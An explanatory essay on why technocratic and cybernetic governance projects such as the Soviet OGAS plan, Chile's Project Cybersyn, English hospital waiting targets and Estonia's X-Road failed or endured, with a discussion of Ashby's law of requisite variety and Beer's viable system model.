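# Why Technocratic and Cybernetic Governance Experiments Failed or Endured

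## What were these experiments, and what counts as failure?

Since the 1950s, governments have tried to steer economies, cities and public services with experts, computers and numerical targets. Soviet scientists planned a national computer network for the command economy. Chile's socialist government linked its factories to a mainframe in Santiago. British ministers set hospitals a maximum waiting time and punished managers who missed it. Some of these projects were never built, and in others people cheated or openly refused to comply. One ended with a military coup, and one, in Estonia, is still in daily use. This history is also relevant to the newer idea of government in which AI systems prepare, make or carry out a large share of decisions.

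Technocracy is rule or administration by people chosen for their expertise, and its defenders justify it more by competence than by election. Few states have been outright technocracies. In a common, milder form, an elected government chooses the goal and gives experts a specific job, such as setting interest rates.

Cybernetics is the science of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations, and it took its name from a 1948 book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. It doesn't prescribe who should rule, so a cybernetic project can be technocratic but need not be. Chile's president, Salvador Allende, told the British cybernetician Stafford Beer that the system Beer was designing for him had to be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic", as Medina recounts in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006).

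The central idea of cybernetics is the feedback loop, a cycle in which a person or device measures a result, compares it with a goal and uses the difference to correct the next action. Wiener, in *Cybernetics*, illustrates it with the household thermostat. The owner sets a temperature. When the house is colder than that, the device opens the damper or sends the furnace more oil, whatever made the house cold. When the house is warmer, it cuts the fuel back.

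Wiener adds that a badly designed thermostat can send the temperature into violent swings, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose a system takes one reading an hour and then shifts the temperature by a fixed multiple of the error. With a multiple of 1.5, a house 2 degrees too cold gets 3 degrees of heat and ends up 1 degree too warm, then half a degree too cold, and the swings die away. With a multiple of 2.5, the same house ends up 3 degrees too warm, then 4.5 degrees too cold, and every swing is bigger than the last. The cure is to correct more gently or to take readings more often. That gives some idea of why Beer wanted daily figures from Chilean factories, in a country where economic statistics had taken six months to collect. (The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby added a further condition, the law of requisite variety: a regulator needs enough different responses to match the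 disturbances it must counter.)

In 2002 (some accounts give 2001), the government told English emergency departments to admit or discharge patients within four hours of arrival. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* gives the required share as 90 per cent of patients at first and 98 per cent by 2005. The target works like a thermostat, with four hours as the setting, the hospital's figures as the temperature reading, and pressure from ministers as the heating. Unlike a thermometer, however, hospitals had a reason to misreport, because their managers faced sanctions for bad figures and the hospitals supplied much of the data ministers saw. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, describe the English regime as targets combined with "an element of terror" and find obvious parallels with the Soviet Union.

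### The cases

| Case | Date | Country | Aim | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAS (All-State Automated System) | 1960s–1980s | Soviet Union | Link computers across the planned economy | No national network; ministries built separate systems |
| Urban Dynamics | 1969 | United States | Simulate how a city grows and decays, to test policies | Much debated; never a routine tool of city government |
| Project Cybersyn | 1971–1973 | Chile | Manage nationalised industry with daily data | Partly built; ended with the coup |
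| World3 | 1972 | Built in the United States for the Club of Rome, an international group | Simulate world population, industry and resources | Famous as a warning; no government steers by it |
| West German census | 1983, then 1987 | West Germany | Count the population and update official registers | Stopped by the Constitutional Court; held later under a new law |
| Public service targets | From 1998 | England | Improve services through measurable goals | Waits fell, gaming followed, ministers later eased the emergency target |
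| X-Road | From 2001 | Estonia | Let separate government databases query each other | Still running; other countries have adopted it |

The seven experiments had different purposes. OGAS and Cybersyn were plans for managing production. Urban Dynamics and World3 were simulations that could only inform decisions. The census gathered facts. The English targets grew out of public service agreements, which Tony Blair's government introduced in 1998. *Learning From the European Experience of Using Targets to Improve Population Health* describes these agreements as sets of measurable objectives for each ministry, with a date attached. X-Road does not steer anything, but is a data exchange layer, meaning shared rules and software that let databases query each other without being merged.

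The experiments also differ greatly in ambition. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov took his plan for OGAS to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, on 1 October 1970. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* describes a scheme to speed up the whole planned economy with computer modelling, and perhaps to introduce electronic money. The plan called for some 20,000 mainframes at major production sites, connected to hundreds of regional centres, according to New East Digital Archive. The Estonian pilot of 2000 connected three databases, according to X-Road's official history, *Project “X-tee” or “Ristmik”*. The Estonian system has lasted longest, but it also started smallest and set out to control least, so any comparison with the others has to allow for that.

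### Four tests

A project can fail in four senses: nobody built it, it didn't work as its designers intended, it didn't last, or it didn't do good. People switch between these senses without noticing, even though a project that failed in one sense often succeeded in another.

The easiest criterion to check is whether a system was built, though a system can be partly built. Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* covers attempts to create a nationwide Soviet computer network from 1959 to 1989. None succeeded, but Soviet ministries did install computers. The historian Slava Gerovitch, quoted in *Human Control and Autonomy in Cybernetic Systems* (2014), calls the outcome a "patchwork of incompatible" systems that tightened each ministry's control over its own enterprises. This was a defeat for the reformers but a fairly good result for the ministries.

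Judging whether a system worked as designed requires comparing daily practice with the plan. Whether it survived is easier to judge, but survival is weak evidence of merit. Officials may keep a useless system because it suits them, and a useful one may be shut down when the government that funded it loses power. Whether a system did good is the hardest to establish, because the answer depends on what would have happened without it and on whose good is being considered.

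Project Cybersyn was partly built. Beer and his Chilean colleagues planned a telex network, statistical software to spot trouble in production figures, an economic simulator, and an operations room where officials would meet to make decisions. Medina found that the government regularly used only the telex network. The software produced its first printout in March 1972, the simulator stayed experimental, and the operations room, the best-known part, never became operational. By May 1973 the system covered, "to some degree", 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, and those industries brought in half of the sector's revenue.

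The parts that existed did not work as designed either. A committee for each branch of industry was supposed to have the first chance to fix a problem, and senior management would be told only if the committee could not. But one engineer recalled that his office ran the afternoon's numbers through the mainframe and sent the results to the state development agency without notifying the managers of the individual firms. The whole project lasted less than two years.

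Yet in October 1972, when a strike by truck owners threatened to bring down the government, officials used the telex lines to learn which roads were open and to send fuel and trucks where people most needed them. Medina concludes in *Project Cybersyn* that the network helped the government survive. Allende's supporters could fairly call that a success, although only one component achieved it, doing a job nobody had designed it for, and the striking truck owners would be unlikely to agree that it did good.

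The English emergency target had almost the opposite record. Ministers could introduce it quickly, since a target needs little more than a rule and a reporting form. It seems to have worked as intended, at least on the official figures. *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments* notes that England met its targets nationally by 2004, while waits did not improve in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no such targets. The target also lasted beyond its first few years. A new coalition government lowered the required share to 95 per cent in 2010, and in 2011 the target became one of several indicators on a dashboard.

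Judging whether an experiment failed first requires deciding what counts as a good result. *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* cites a systematic review which found that the four-hour waiting target had not consistently improved clinical outcomes. But patients dislike long waits, so a shorter wait has some value in itself, and the finding doesn't show that the target failed completely.

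The targets for planned hospital treatment had a clearer downside. The government wanted to cut the maximum inpatient wait from about 18 months to 6 by the end of 2005. Waits began to fall, but *Space, place and (waiting) time* reports that overall hospital activity increased little and that hospitals met the target by treating the longest waiters ahead of people with more urgent needs. A study by the economist Graham Cookson, summarised by OHE, a British health economics institute, also found that the regime cut waiting times but worsened other measures of quality, such as readmission rates. The targets worked if the aim was shorter waits, but the evidence is much less favourable if the aim was better care.

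### Six candidate causes

Six explanations come up again and again when people ask why such projects go wrong.

- Distorted information: the people who report to the centre have reasons to shade what they report.
- Fixation on metrics: staff attend to what the centre counts and neglect the rest. Some English emergency doctors lost practice in skills such as complex suturing, because under pressure of time they referred those patients to other specialties.
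- Missing tacit knowledge: the centre lacks the practical know-how that people use but cannot fully write down. Beer thought nobody better qualified to model a factory than a man who had spent his life working in it, but Chilean engineers often ignored the workers and dealt with management.
- Lack of consent: the people whom a system counts or governs refuse to go along, as many West Germans did when their government tried to hold a census.
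- Resistance by officials and elites: a shared system threatens somebody's control. When Colonel Anatoly Kitov proposed that Soviet military computer centres should solve economic problems in peacetime, the armed forces did not want to share, as Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*.
- Change of regime: the government falls and the project goes with it.

Distorted information and fixation on metrics are easy to confuse. Target gaming, which means meeting a measured target by means that defeat its purpose, covers both. A hospital that records a five-hour wait as four hours is distorting information, and an honest auditor would catch it. The auditor would not catch a hospital that fixates on the metric by neglecting unmeasured work to see everyone within four hours, because its reported waits are accurate.

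### What a handful of cases can show

None of these projects was an experiment in the scientific sense, with a control group and a planned comparison. There are also only seven cases, which can cover at most seven of the 64 possible combinations of six causes, each either present or absent. No statistical method can separate the effects of the causes with so few cases. The remaining approach is to study each case closely and use whatever good comparisons can be found in the historical record.

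The choice of cases makes this worse, because writers over-study famous failures. Cybersyn has a photogenic control room and a full-length history, Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), while far fewer historians study payroll and pension databases that have worked for decades. Someone who looks only at failures will find a cause in every one of them and never learn that the successes had it too. Departmental rivalry, for example, doesn't seem enough to explain what happened to OGAS, because Estonia built its system despite having isolated databases, many separate bodies in charge of them, and organisational battles over how to connect them. Rivalry may still matter a great deal, but perhaps only when a project requires agencies to give something up. In Estonia, each ministry manages access to its own database, as GovInsider's *Estonia’s X-Road* explains.

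Causes also overlap within a single case. *Human Control and Autonomy in Cybernetic Systems* gives two reasons for the Soviet disappointment: a perfect "objective" model of the economy proved impossible, and existing bureaucracies would not cede authority. Either might have been enough. Peters compares the Soviet Union with the United States, where ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, went online in 1969 with the help of well-managed state subsidies and collaboration. The comparison is useful, but it can't isolate institutions as the cause, because ARPANET connected computers so that people could communicate, while Glushkov wanted to run an economy.

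Projects that stopped early are hard to judge. Because the coup cut short work on Cybersyn, Medina writes, it is impossible to say how the finished system might have furthered Chile's revolution. Admirers therefore cannot claim that it would have worked, nor can critics use the coup as evidence against its design. Evidence from before the coup still counts. One member of the team complained that he had not seen "a single manager really motivated by the central concept". But he was watching managers in a collapsing economy, so his complaint is weaker evidence of how they would have behaved in calmer times.

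We can draw firmer conclusions about the hospital targets, because neighbouring health services did not use them and other countries copied them. *New Zealand's emergency department target* reports that the effects of a similar four-hour target in Australia varied considerably between states, depending on how much each state government emphasised it. New Zealand set no formal penalties for missing its six-hour target, but its health minister put heavy pressure on hospitals, and by 2012 every health district had reached the target or come very close. Much of the targets' effect probably came from political pressure rather than from the number itself. However, these comparisons rely heavily on official waiting times, which hospitals had strong reasons to make look better than they were.

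Estonia's X-Road carried 374.9 million queries between 1,000 organisations in July 2026, according to National Capability Benchmark's *X-Road national data exchange layer*. The count shows that the system has lasted and is used, but not whether it has made Estonians better off.

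## How much control does a complex society require?

Cybernetics has one precise result that bears on this question, the law of requisite variety, which Ashby published in 1956. Under this law, a regulator needs enough responses to match the disturbances it faces. Variety is the number of distinct states a system can be in, often counted in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of states. The law is a theorem about the arrangement of symbols in a table, so no new machine can overturn it, though people can misapply it.

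### The law as a game

Ashby explained the law as a game. Suppose a health ministry faces eight kinds of trouble in its hospitals and has only two possible responses. In the table below, each row is a kind of trouble and each column is a response. A row is drawn at random, the ministry sees it and picks a column, and the letter where the two meet is the outcome.

| Trouble | Ministry sends money | Ministry sends inspectors |
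|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |
| 5 | e | f |
| 6 | f | e |
| 7 | g | h |
| 8 | h | g |

The ministry would like the same outcome whatever goes wrong. The best it can do is to send money for the odd-numbered troubles and inspectors for the even-numbered ones, which leaves four outcomes: a, c, e and g. No cleverer plan can beat this. Each letter appears only once in a column, so with two columns a single letter can cover at most two rows, and eight rows need at least four letters. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction:

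variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Here that is 3 bits minus 1 bit, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes.

The proof requires that no letter occur twice in the same column, meaning that if the ministry responds in the same way to two different troubles, it gets two different results. Real hospitals often break this condition. Spare beds, for example, can absorb both a flu outbreak and a coach crash without any new decision. *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore subtracts another term for such buffering. If each letter could occur twice in a column, this term would be 1 bit and the minimum number of outcomes would fall from four to two.

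The law gives only a minimum. If inspectors had the same effect as money, the ministry would nominally have two responses but still get eight outcomes. The ministry also has to find out which trouble it is facing, which requires a channel with enough capacity. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send the general 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. The general therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the 10 million needed for complete regulation.

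How much control a society requires therefore depends partly on how much variation its government will tolerate. In the example, a ministry that insists on a single outcome needs at least eight responses, while one that accepts any of four outcomes may need only two. Ashby used the same reasoning to argue that Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly called total, had only one man's worth of control as a regulator. Millions obeyed him, but the law concerns the range of responses a regulator can make, and the officials who dealt with the country's daily troubles presumably supplied most of those themselves.

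### Reducing variety and amplifying responses

Beer (1989) writes in *The Viable System Model* that a regulator with too little variety can either reduce ("attenuate") the variety that reaches it or amplify its own.

Governments reduce variety all the time. A tax office makes millions of people with different lives fill in the same form. A ministry can ask hospitals to report only the figures that fall outside agreed limits. Both methods discard differences that may matter. The English emergency target reduced everything that happened in a department to one percentage, so ministers had no way of telling whether the department had run well on a given night or had only made its figures look good.

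Delegation is the usual way to amplify. A minister cannot decide 10,000 disability claims, but can write a rule and train officials to apply it with some discretion. AI systems that decide individual cases would be amplifiers of this kind. Some instructions, however, don't gain from being sent to more people. Beer contrasts a map reference or a personal file, which contains a lot of detail for other people to use, with an order to cut all costs by 10 per cent. If 500 offices receive that order, they all respond in the same way.

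More information doesn't help by itself. Beer's example is psychiatry, where doctors had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments. However finely they sorted their patients, they could only choose among those few treatments. A ministry would have the same problem if it bought a display of hospital data but could still only send money or inspectors.

Beer thought governments constantly broke the law of requisite variety. He wrote that police procedures lack the variety to suppress crime and that Britain's Finance Act, the annual tax law, lacks the variety to regulate tax evasion. When people complained that the law of requisite variety is a tautology, he answered that "all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong", and when they complained that it is a truism, he asked why managers act as if it were false. Both answers are a fair defence of the theorem,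 but they do not show that the police or the tax authorities fall short of it. That is a factual claim, and Beer gives no count of the variety on either side.

### What the "good regulator" theorem proves

Even a regulator with many possible responses has to choose the right one each time. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) call a regulator the best possible if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are and is zero if the same thing always happens. They prove that the simplest such regulator makes one fixed response to each state of the system.

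To prove this, suppose that during a nurses' strike the ministry sometimes sends money and sometimes sends army medics, with different results. It could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response whose result is already more common overall. So a regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes never mixes responses that lead to different results in the same situation. It might mix responses that lead to the same result, but this adds needless complication, so the simplest such regulator uses only one response for each situation.

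In Conant and Ashby's proof, a regulator counts as a model if the state of the system fixes its response. A card that lists what to do in each emergency qualifies, although nobody could use it to predict anything. Even a regulator that does the same thing in every state would qualify, if that worked best. The theorem also allows for regulators that are not models and do equally well, though they are needlessly complex. It therefore doesn't support the much bigger claim, suggested by the paper's title, that a government must build a model of the economy before it can steer it. Conant and Ashby encouraged this reading by writing that their theorem moves model-making "from optional to compulsory".

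Low entropy can also accompany a bad result. A ministry that kept every patient waiting exactly nine hours would count as an optimal regulator of waiting times, because the waits would be perfectly predictable.

For a government, the more useful part of the paper may be its distinction between regulating by error and regulating by cause. A thermostat regulates by error, because the room has to get colder before the heating comes on. So does a ministry that waits for bad figures before it acts. A cow in icy wind regulates by cause, because nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body starts to make more heat before its blood has cooled at all. Conant and Ashby argue that control by error always leaves some variation in the result, whereas control by cause can in principle remove it.

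### The viable system model in one ministry

Beer wanted to know what an organisation needs if it is to survive in a changing environment. After some 30 years of work, much of it in the steel industry, he settled on five functions, which he called Systems One to Five and considered both necessary and sufficient. Schwaninger and Scheef (2016), in *A Test of the Viable System Model*, define each of them, and in a health ministry they would look roughly like this:

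- System One does the work. Here it is the hospitals, each with its own managers.
- System Two coordinates the hospitals through schedules, common standards and shared information. Without it, two neighbouring hospitals might turn ambulances away on the same night, each assuming that the other was open.
- System Three runs the whole service from day to day, dividing the budget and agreeing goals with each hospital. It includes an auditing channel, by which inspectors look at wards directly and don't have to rely on what managers report.
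- System Four looks outward and ahead, at an ageing population or a new virus.
- System Five decides what the ministry is for. It also settles conflicts between System Three, which wants money for this winter's beds, and System Four, which wants money for the next epidemic.

The model's main use is diagnosis. If System Two is missing, hospitals fight each other for resources. If System Four is missing, Beer expects Systems Three and Five to collapse into each other, especially when the people at the top were promoted from day-to-day management. A minister who used to run a hospital will tend to step in whenever a hospital has a bad night, because that is the work the minister understands, and nobody is left to think about next year. Beer compares such an organisation to a cat without a higher brain, which can kick when prodded but cannot plan.

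The same five functions recur at every level, a property Beer calls recursion. Each hospital is a viable system with its own coordination, management, outlook and purpose, and each large department inside it may be one too. The ministry is in turn part of System One of the state, which at the lowest level consists of citizens. Recursion helps the model deal with variety because each level handles most of its own problems and passes only the rest to the level above.

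With this filtering, an emergency can get lost in the summaries, so Beer added an alarm he called algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. *The Viable System Model* (Beckford, 1993) defines it as a device for sending pain or pleasure signals to senior management. If a hospital's oxygen supply is running low, for example, its managers get the alarm first. If they don't fix the problem within an agreed time, the alarm goes to the ministry without waiting for the monthly report. The signal doesn't have to explain the problem and can be as little as 1 bit, so it doesn't swamp the people at the top. But somebody has to set it off, and managers who expect punishment for bad news have a reason not to. An automatic alarm avoids this only for things a sensor can measure, such as oxygen pressure.

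### Objections to the model

Nobody can count the variety of a society. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls attempts to apply the law to institutions or whole nations "more art than science". Size is part of the problem, but a deeper problem is that the count depends on the observer. If an observer records each of a hospital's 30 wards as full or not full, the hospital has about a billion possible states, or 30 bits of variety. Adding a third category, "nearly full", raises the variety to about 48 bits, although nothing in the hospital has changed.

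Beer replies, in part, that the possible states of a society are far from equally likely, because common causes constrain many of them. He adds that a mismatch is sometimes visible without counting, as in his psychiatric example. This seems right when the gap is enormous, but it does not help a minister decide whether 200 inspectors are enough, which is closer to the question ministers face.

Another objection is that the model fits any organisation after the fact. If an organisation exists, it must be viable, and a determined analyst can always find five functions in it. Beer answered that an organisation that exists today may not exist tomorrow, and that it may survive without working effectively (his example was universities) or efficiently (hospitals). But this answer makes the theory harder to refute. A defender can count the death of an organisation without a System Four as confirmation,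 and can call the organisation ailing if it lives for another 50 years. Beer also conceded that the boundaries of a viable system and the choice of five functions are arbitrary.

The most serious objection for a government is that the model takes the system's purposes as given. Werner Ulrich, a Swiss planning theorist, made this objection in a 1981 critique of the Chilean work. He argued that Beer's cybernetics dealt only with pursuing a purpose, which a well-designed machine can do, and not with questioning a purpose or choosing a new one, which people do. If he was right, a dictator could use the model as effectively as an elected president did.

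Beer argued in his defence that System Five exists to settle questions of purpose, and that the model "does not create the problems that it makes explicit". He admitted that there are as many views of a health system's purpose as there are interests involved. He also liked to tell how he had assumed that System Five in Chile was the president, until Allende told him it was the people. The story shows that the model can accommodate a democratic answer, but not that it requires one. Beer added that "a gang of thugs" might take over the presidency, as he said happened in 1973, and the five boxes would look the same afterwards.

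His answer on freedom is weaker still. He replied to those who worried about people inside an oppressive system, "let them by all means get out", if they can. Unhappy employees can usually resign, but citizens often have nowhere to go. Schwaninger and Scheef mention a 1983 version of Ulrich's critique and set it aside as normative, not empirical. That may justify leaving it out of a survey, but it doesn't answer the critique.

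### Tests of the model

Most of the evidence for the viable system model comes from case studies, many of them written by consultants or enthusiasts. Schwaninger and Scheef say they know of no published report of a failed application. They don't treat this as a warning sign, but it looks like one, because failures probably go unreported. Beckford's thesis is a partial exception. He used the model to reorganise a car dealership and promises to report both successes and failures, including matters on which the model was no help.

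Schwaninger and Scheef review two earlier attempts at a wider test. In 2005, Frost studied informal groups of specialists at the engineering company Siemens and found that those with more developed versions of the five functions tended to last longer. In 2006, Crisan Tran surveyed start-up companies and got mixed results, although System Four was linked to viability.

Their own test is the largest of the three. They surveyed people attending a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, and analysed 261 complete responses, most of them from senior managers. Respondents used forty items to rate how well developed each of the five functions was in their organisation. To measure viability, they asked the same people to place their organisation's culture between pairs of opposites such as open and closed, or modest and arrogant. Better development of Systems One, Two, Four and Five was in each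 case associated with a healthier culture. For System Three, the central operational management, the association was slightly negative overall and clearly negative in small firms.

Schwaninger and Scheef conclude that the study "strongly corroborates" Beer's theory, but its design is too weak to support that conclusion. A manager who is proud of the firm will tend to rate both its planning and its culture highly, and that alone would produce most of these correlations. Culture is also a very indirect measure of survival, and the results for three financial measures were inconclusive. Beer claimed that the five functions are necessary and sufficient, yet most of the organisations had no function that scored above 3 on a five-point scale, and all of them were still operating. To explain the unwelcome result for System Three, Schwaninger and Scheef suggest that central management has taken on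 new forms that their questions missed. They may be right, but critics who think the theory can be made to fit any result would expect this kind of explanation. Only 11 of the questionnaires came from public or non-profit bodies, so the survey provides almost no evidence about governments.

### Central or dispersed control?

The law of requisite variety counts responses, wherever they happen to sit, which is why believers in central planning and believers in local freedom have both claimed it. Suppose that ten hospitals each face one of eight troubles, independently of one another. Together they can be in about a billion combinations of trouble, or 30 bits. A minister who wanted to hold every outcome steady from one desk would need 30 bits of responses. Ten hospital managers with 3 bits each have the same 30 bits between them, and none of them has to deal with more than eight possibilities.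 Delegation does not reduce the total, but it cuts it into pieces that a person can handle. (The economist Friedrich Hayek had reached a similar conclusion by a different route, from the way knowledge is scattered among people.)

A planner can accept all of this and reply that the law only means the centre needs more capacity, such as a bigger computer and faster telephone lines. The planner also has a good argument for central control when problems are connected. In an epidemic, a hospital that solves its own shortage by buying every ventilator on the market makes its neighbours' shortages worse, so ten managers who each act sensibly for their own hospital could do worse than one manager responsible for all ten.

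Beer intended to disperse control. Medina contrasts his work with that of the US military and think tanks such as RAND, which led to computer systems for top-down command. In his *Designing Freedom* lectures, Beer called for institutions that would "produce freedom as an output". P2P Foundation's *Stafford Beer’s Organizational Cybernetics* says this view converges with that of anarchists such as Peter Kropotkin, who also thought that individual freedom comes from the way people organise, but adds that Beer was not an anarchist.

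The model is more ambiguous than the lectures. Autonomy in Beer's sense does not mean "zero interference", and System Three may override a hospital when the cohesion of the whole service is at stake. Someone has to judge when it is, and a nervous ministry can describe almost any local decision as a threat to the whole. On balance the theory favours local control of local troubles and gives the centre a fairly narrow job, but nothing in it stops the centre from doing more. According to Medina's *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014), the struggle between centralisation and decentralisation in Chile ran through both the design of Cybersyn and Allende's wider hopes for democratic socialism.

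## What ended Project Cybersyn in Chile?

The Chilean military stopped work on Cybersyn after the coup of 11 September 1973. Some admirers believe the coup ended a system that was about to prove itself, while sceptics doubt that much of a system existed. Which view is right depends on what the project did day to day and how much that differed from Beer's design.

Allende's government had nationalised firms faster than it could manage them. By the end of 1971 it had taken over the large mining companies and 68 other firms. Fewer than a quarter of the firms it expropriated in its first year were on its original list, partly because workers sometimes seized factories without waiting for the president. The government put its own managers, called interventors, in charge. Medina writes that it divided these posts evenly among the coalition parties, regardless of the talent each had to offer. Many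 interventors were able and hard-working, but some were unqualified or corrupt, and workers at some firms refused to listen to a manager from a rival party.

Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, was the third most senior official at Corfo, the state development corporation responsible for nationalisation. He knew Beer's ideas because he had worked for Beer's consulting firm in Chile as a student. On 13 July 1971 he wrote to Beer that he could now apply "scientific views on management and organization" on a national scale. Beer replied that he would give up any of his other contracts for the chance to help. Beer, who became the project's scientific director, arrived on 4 November and charged 500 dollars a day. Over the next two years he made eleven visits of about two weeks each, so he spent only about five months in the country.

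Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) gives a less flattering account of these origins. It describes a small, ambitious faction exploiting the confusion after a strike at the Yarur textile mill to push the project into economic policy and strengthen its own position in the coalition. The two accounts are compatible, since officials can want both a working system and more influence.

### The four parts

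The national computer company, ECOM, owned four mainframes, all in heavy demand, and could offer the project time on only one. But the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed. A telex machine sends typed text over a telephone line and prints it at the other end, so Beer planned to connect many factories to one computer by way of typists. His design had four parts:

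- Cybernet was the telex network.
- Cyberstride was the statistical software. Consultants at Arthur Andersen in London wrote a temporary version, while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one. When a figure looked unusual, the program estimated whether it was a one-off, a lasting jump or the start of a trend.
- CHECO was a simulator of the Chilean economy, which a team in England built with software by Jay Forrester of MIT. Its first results were disappointing, and the team blamed out-of-date national statistics. The developers eventually abandoned it, according to Gómez-Venegas (2021), in *Cybersyn desde la “escuela berlinesa” de estudios y teorías de medios*.
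- The operations room had seven fibreglass chairs with buttons in the armrests, which changed the pictures on the wall screens. These looked like computer displays, but they were slides, and graphic designers had drawn the diagrams on them by hand. On 30 December 1972 Allende sat in one of the chairs and pushed a button, Medina reports.

### One factory's figures

Before a plant could join, an engineer had to visit it and draw a flowchart of production, with quantities at each link, to find the bottlenecks. In a cement works, for instance, the mill is a bottleneck if it cannot take all the limestone that the crusher delivers. As Gómez-Venegas explains, the engineer recorded three values for each process. Actuality was what it produced now, capability was the most it could produce under present conditions, and potentiality was the most it could produce after feasible improvements. Beer turned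 these into ratios:

productivity = actuality ÷ capability

latency = capability ÷ potentiality

performance = productivity × latency = actuality ÷ potentiality

Suppose a mill grinds 2,000 tonnes of stone a day but could grind 2,500 with its current equipment and 3,000 with better parts. Its productivity is 80 per cent, its latency 83 per cent and its performance 67 per cent. Low productivity suggests a problem the plant could fix straight away, while low latency suggests one that needs investment.

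The team chose about five indicators per plant. A message from the Melón cement works, dated 19 January 1972, has six:

| Indicator | Figure (presumably tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Coal in stock | 9,868 |
| Cement in stock | 17,497 |
| Stone in stock | 42,995 |
| Stone milled | 2,012 |
| Cement produced | 2,235 |
| Clinker produced (the burnt material that goes into cement) | 1,885 |

Someone at the plant, probably a secretary, typed each figure after a 22-letter code and the date. The telex machine could also store the message as holes in a paper tape, a detail that Gómez-Venegas (2019), in *Cybersyn y la memoria simbólica del papel*, treats as central to how the system worked. (The Melón message is two months older than the first Cyberstride printout, so it may have been a trial.)

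In Beer's design, the software would compare each figure with the plant's normal range and discard those that fell inside it. If the mill's output dropped too far, the alert would first go only to the interventor at Melón, who would have a fixed time to fix the problem. If the problem lasted longer, the alert would go to the committee for that branch of industry, then to Corfo's general management, and finally to senior officials in the operations room. Beer called the choice of recovery time "designing freedom". With four days, for example, Melón could repair its own mill without anyone in Santiago being alerted.

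Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean software team, remembered results going straight from the mainframe to Corfo, without any alert to the interventor. Santiago would therefore have received the computer's report of the broken mill before Melón did, and Melón would have had no grace period. Used this way, the system was a faster version of ordinary reporting to head office. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) cites Cybersyn's "selective escalation", the passing of only some problems to higher levels, as a strength. That describes the design fairly, but on Benadof's account it didn't happen in practice. He was speaking some thirty years later, so his memory does not prove that no plant ever received an alert.

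The data also arrived more slowly than the phrase "real time" suggests. Firms reported once a day, and processing delays on the first computer, an IBM 360/50, sometimes exceeded 48 hours, so a fault on Monday might not show up in Santiago until Thursday. According to Medina, the team then moved to a less busy machine.

The volume of data cannot have caused those delays. Allende told Congress that the system covered 26.7 per cent of nationalised industries by May 1973, which comes to just over 100. At five indicators each, that makes about 500 numbers a day. A line of the Melón message is about 40 characters long, so the daily intake would have been around 20,000 characters, or ten typed pages. The delays probably arose because other users were waiting for the same computer.

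Five numbers also leave out most of what happens in a factory. If officials sorted each number into low, normal or high, they could distinguish only 243 states of a plant, or about 8 bits in Ashby's terms. That might show that a mill had slowed down, but not whether the cause was a worn bearing, a missing spare part or a quarrel over wages.

### The October strike

In October 1972 some 40,000 truck owners, with substantial money from the US government, went on strike and blocked roads. Business associations supported them and locked out their own workers. In response, Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace and set up others for transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and supplies. Telex machines, many already in place for Cybersyn, connected the centres. At Corfo 20 machines ran at once, and Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day.

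Gustavo Silva, Corfo's executive secretary for energy at the time, told Medina that the network let the government coordinate about 200 loyal trucks against the 40,000 strikers. With so few trucks, even one wasted journey down a blocked road was a serious loss, so prompt news about roads and fuel was valuable.

None of this needed Cyberstride. The team had planned to have 30 firms reporting by August 1972. If each sent one message a day, the strike traffic was more than 60 times the routine traffic. Officials could also use ordinary sentences to report things that a plant's five indicators didn't cover, such as a blocked road or a stranded load of flour, and the people who read the messages had the authority to act on them. This fits the law of requisite variety rather well, but any government with enough telex machines and a competent emergency staff could have done the same. Because of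 Cybersyn, many of the machines and people who knew how to use them were already in place.

After the strike, Corfo used the network to compile a daily report on production, transport and trouble spots, with figures a few days old instead of six months old. Staff delivered the report to the palace by hand, and the government used it to follow national production until September 1973. This was perhaps the project's most solid achievement outside an emergency, and it too depended more on the telex than on the forecasting software.

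The strike ended on 2 November, but the telex network was not the government's only means of survival, since three senior military officers had joined the cabinet by the time the crisis was over. When the truck owners struck again in August 1973, officials once more knew which roads were open and which trucks were available, but they could not stop opponents from attacking the trucks, buses and trains that kept running. By the middle of the month, 20 people were dead.

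### "Chile Run by Computer"

On 7 January 1973 the *Observer*, a British newspaper, ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer" and reported that a system to control the entire economy had secretly gone into operation. Medina calls this portrayal damaging and untrue. That month *Ercilla*, a Chilean weekly, called the system Mr Beer's Big Brother, and in March the magazine *Qué Pasa* wrote that Allende's coalition "controls us by computer".

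Some academics were just as hostile. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, quotes a 1973 review in which John Adams called Beer's model "computerized" tyranny, and Ulrich's charge that the Chilean tool came close to "managerial fascism". Thomas replies that these critics never defined what they meant by freedom. He also applies a test from the philosopher Karl Popper and concludes that Allende's government was not hostile to democracy.

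The newspapers were wrong about what had been built. The system's ten pages a day of figures on stocks, output and absence rates would have been a poor basis for a police state. Herb Grosch, an American computer expert who detested the project, doubted that anyone could build a model on that scale in a few months with such primitive equipment, and he was closer to the truth than the *Observer*'s story.

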